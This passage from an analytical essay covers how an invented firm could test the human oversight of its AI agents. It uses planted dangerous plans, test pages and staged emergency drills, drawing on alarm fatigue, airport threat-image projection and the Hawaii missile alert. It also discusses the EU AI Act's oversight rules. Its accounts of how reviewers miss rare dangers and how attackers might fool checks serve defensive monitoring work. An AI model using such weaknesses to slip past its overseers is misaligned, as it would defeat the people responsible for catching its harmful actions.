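Hospitals have often cut alarms drastically without being able to tell how this affected patients. In a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center, staff changed patients' electrodes every day, widened some default limits and adjusted others to the individual patient. They also moved heart-rate alarms from the warning level to the crisis level. Audible alarms fell by 89% in a six-week pilot, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, according to PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*.

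Becker's Hospital Review reports that nobody attributed any adverse events to the changes, and ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* says they had "no negative impact on patient safety". Six weeks in one unit is too short a trial to support ECRI's claim. If the unit normally averaged one serious missed event every six weeks, it would have a 37% chance of seeing none in a given six weeks. If the changes doubled that rate, the chance of seeing none would still be 14%.

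Other programmes had mixed results. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a study in which staff lowered the limit for blood-oxygen alarms to 88% and added a 15-second delay. Alarms fell by more than 80%, presumably because many dips correct themselves. But Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and a training session did not do enough to relieve alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit.

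*Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, a study of anaesthesia, reports that adverse outcomes connected with alarm handling became less common after a programme of better practice. Those related to monitor threshold settings, for instance, fell from 25 to 14. But the baseline group had only 30 cases, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

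Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications on quieter intensive care, eight of which reported original work. They found that the benefits varied and that it is unknown how long they last, and they called for future studies to measure patient safety as well as noise. There is therefore good evidence from hospitals that staff can remove most alarms, but very little on whether removing them makes patients more or less safe.

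The firm can avoid part of this problem by running last year's messages through the new settings before it changes a ceiling or a delay. This shows which known emergencies the gate would have held back. A hospital can do the same with its stored alarms. But a replay can't show how nurses or engineers would have responded, so the firm still needs live tests.

### Why people miss rare dangers

An auditor who has read 300 harmless messages may overlook a harmful one that comes next. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this *prevalence effect* in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled (described in Chen and Howe, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, 2016). *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of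 a mobile game about airport security found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and are more inclined to answer that nothing is there. In easy tasks, some of the misses are slips of the finger, and letting people correct their last answer removes these, but it doesn't help in harder tasks. Forcing people to wait before they answer has not eliminated the effect either, which is a reason for caution about the deliberate pauses that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who review AI agents. Adding a second reader has had mixed results, partly because two people tend to miss the same targets.

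The effect matters more for audits and for the 40 plans the engineer approves each shift than it does for Pages. More than half of the Pages are useful in a normal month at the firm, whereas a dangerous plan may come along only a few times a year.

Wolfe's team later found a remedy. They had people search 1,000 X-ray images, 2% of which contained a target, and interrupted the task with ten bursts of 40 images. Half of the images in each burst contained a target, and people learned after each answer whether they were right. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to say they saw a target without getting better at telling targets from harmless objects.

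Later experiments had mixed results on whether planted targets also sharpen people's judgement. Two studies, one with cytologists and one with newly trained airport screeners, found that bursts of planted targets did. Scientific American reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners' improvement lasted into the next set of bags, where weapons were rare again. Chen and Howe planted extra targets among simulated breast scans, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no clear gain in accuracy. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics, though only 13 people were first readers in each version of the task.

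In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered single planted targets through a search for letters. In one experiment, students found 75.6% of the real targets with the planted targets and 68.0% without them, and false alarms did not increase. In another, students looked for two different letters. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other.

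The firm should therefore plant every kind of danger it can think of, such as deletions, leaks and wrongful payments, but it shouldn't expect this to prepare its engineers for kinds nobody has thought of. These experiments also used pictures, whereas a reviewer has to understand a plan to see that it's dangerous. No one seems to have tested planted examples on people who review plans from AI agents.

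### Test images at airports

Many airports already test their security screeners during ordinary work. X-ray machines project stored images of weapons onto passengers' bags, record whether the screener reacts, and notify the screener at once if the weapon was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests with 728 screeners at a European airport, where about 2.9% of bags were meant to contain a projected image.

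In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint, and screeners stopped 79% of them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of stopping a real item. The scores therefore help predict how well a screener detects real items, but they overstate that ability, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items.

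About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the differences between scores reflected real differences between people. A reliability of 0.9, which suits decisions about somebody's job, would have taken between 357 and 728 images. If the firm has five duty engineers and sends one test page per shift, each engineer gets about 18 a month and needs between five and six months to reach 100. After a month or two, the test pages are useful for judging the design but not for ranking the engineers. The number of test pages needed will not be the same as the number of images, because it depends on how much the engineers actually differ.

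Planted images also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and found visible flaws or implausible scenes in 34%. For example, a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. A screener can learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. The firm's engineers could do the same if every planted plan named a database that doesn't exist.

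At the airport's rate of 2.9%, the firm would plant about one flawed plan among the 40 in each shift. That is enough to measure how often engineers catch flawed plans, but probably not enough to make the engineers more alert. In Becker's experiments with two letters, a quarter of the images in the helpful condition were planted. Ten extra plans per shift would take the engineer 50 minutes, so the firm should use planted plans mainly to measure performance. It should also retire those that nearly everyone catches, since scores near 100% are no longer useful for comparing good arrangements.

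### Two drills with the same email

The firm uses test pages and planted plans to test the engineer. It also stages one real emergency and one false one to test the whole route from a stranger to the engineer. It keeps a copy of the payment database that the gate's checks can read just as they read the live one.

In the real drill, a test account starts deleting rows from the copy, and someone emails from an unknown address to say that an intruder is wiping the payment database. The gate should confirm the loss and send a Page. In the false drill, the same email arrives but nobody touches the copy, so the claim should end up in the Digest.

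Both drills must use the same wording so that only the facts differ. If the gate pages someone in both, it is reacting to the wording or its check is faulty. If it pages no one in either, it is blocking all strangers.

Most runs don't need the engineer, because the firm can send the resulting Pages to a log. It can repeat the drill dozens of times in a day, with calm and frantic wording, different kinds of damage, and routes through one, two or three agents. To be 95% confident that the gate promotes more than 80% of real emergencies, the firm needs at least 45 successes in 50 runs. A gate with a true rate of 90% will reach 45 only about six times in ten, so after a narrow failure the firm should run more drills before it rebuilds anything.

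The firm needs more false drills because strangers send so many false claims. If 1,000 staged claims produce no Page, the true rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, the firm's 500 monthly outside claims would produce one or two false Pages a month. A thousand rewordings of one email would mostly test the same check, so some drills should include an attacker's preparations, such as typing deletion commands into the shop's search box or overloading the database so that a check can't finish.

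Once a month, at an hour the engineer doesn't know in advance, a real drill goes all the way through. The firm times how long the engineer takes to accept the Page and choose the right step. Twelve drills a year are too few for a reliable percentage, but they can expose a dead phone or a missing permission.

### The missile alert in Hawaii

A drill can itself cause a false alarm. At 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile and said that this was not a drill. The agency had been holding an exercise, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, concluded that the "employee who triggered the false alert believed that the missile threat was real," as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

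The invented firm would have given this sender a Page ceiling, because the officer had a proven identity, the authority to send alerts and every reason to be careful. Ceilings limit what strangers can do, but they don't protect against an honest mistake by a trusted sender. For the most drastic messages, the firm can have a second person or an independent reading confirm even a trusted sender's claim, as long as the check takes seconds.

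The military quickly established that there was no missile. The agency still took 13 minutes to tell the public on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. Next TV's *FCC*, on the regulator's preliminary findings, attributes the delay partly to the state having no plan for correcting a false alarm. Most of the 38 minutes of fear therefore came from having no way to retract the message.

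The firm needs a prepared correction that can go to everyone who received the Page, by the same route and with the same sound. The sender should be able to issue it without asking a manager. But an intruder might try to use a correction to cancel a true Page, so the gate should attach the correction to the Page instead of deleting the Page, and show who sent the correction and what evidence supports it. If the firm's own checks still find that rows are disappearing, the Page stays in force and the engineer sees both messages.

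WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC also advised agencies to stop using "This is not a drill" in drills. The firm has a harder choice, since an engineer who knows that a Page is a drill may respond differently. It can tell its engineers that unannounced drills happen and have the gate mark each one in its own records. When the engineer picks an action, the gate shows that the Page was a drill before any command runs. Because a real emergency may have started in the meantime, the engineer then checks the live systems again, as airport screeners must re-examine a bag once the planted image is gone.

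### Pass marks for the firm

The firm sets these marks before it starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results:

| Measure | Pass mark | If the firm misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful Pages over three months | At least 50% | Require checks for the worst source |
| Time within which engineers read 90% of Pages | 5 minutes | Compare sources and hours of the shift |
| Test pages judged correctly | At least 80% | Lower the interruption budget |
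| Staged real emergencies that lead to a Page | At least 45 of 50 | Repair or add checks |
| Staged false emergencies that lead to a Page | None of 1,000 | Find what fooled the checks |
| Urgent messages among the 300 audited each month | At most one | Trace each one back to its cause |
| Time from learning that a Page is false to correcting it | 2 minutes | Simplify the correction |

The 50% in the first row is a judgement. It is close to the share of alerts that were true for the air traffic controllers who showed no cry-wolf effect, but those controllers also had radar screens in front of them. The audit's pass mark separates good gates from bad ones fairly well. A gate that missed two emergencies a month, both among the held-back claims, would pass 96% of the time, and the broken gate with 20 misses would fail about 83% of the time.

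Auditors can overlook urgent messages too, so the firm should plant a few in each batch of 300. If an auditor catches only eight in ten of the planted messages, finding no emergencies in a random sample of 300 puts the upper limit on missed emergencies at about 125 a month instead of 100.

### What European law asks of human oversight

Some firms will also have to show a regulator that their oversight works. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

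These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment published on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Agents that write code or answer customers' email will usually fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 14 would not apply to most of the invented firm's work.

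For the systems it covers, the article doesn't limit how many requests an overseer may get, set a deadline for responding, or specify which sources may interrupt. It also doesn't require anyone to measure how many dangerous actions the overseer catches. A provider could give one person a working stop button and 800 approval requests per shift and argue that it had met each item on the list, though few people would call that oversight effective. The EU delayed the rules partly so that technical standards would be ready first, and those standards could settle some of these questions.
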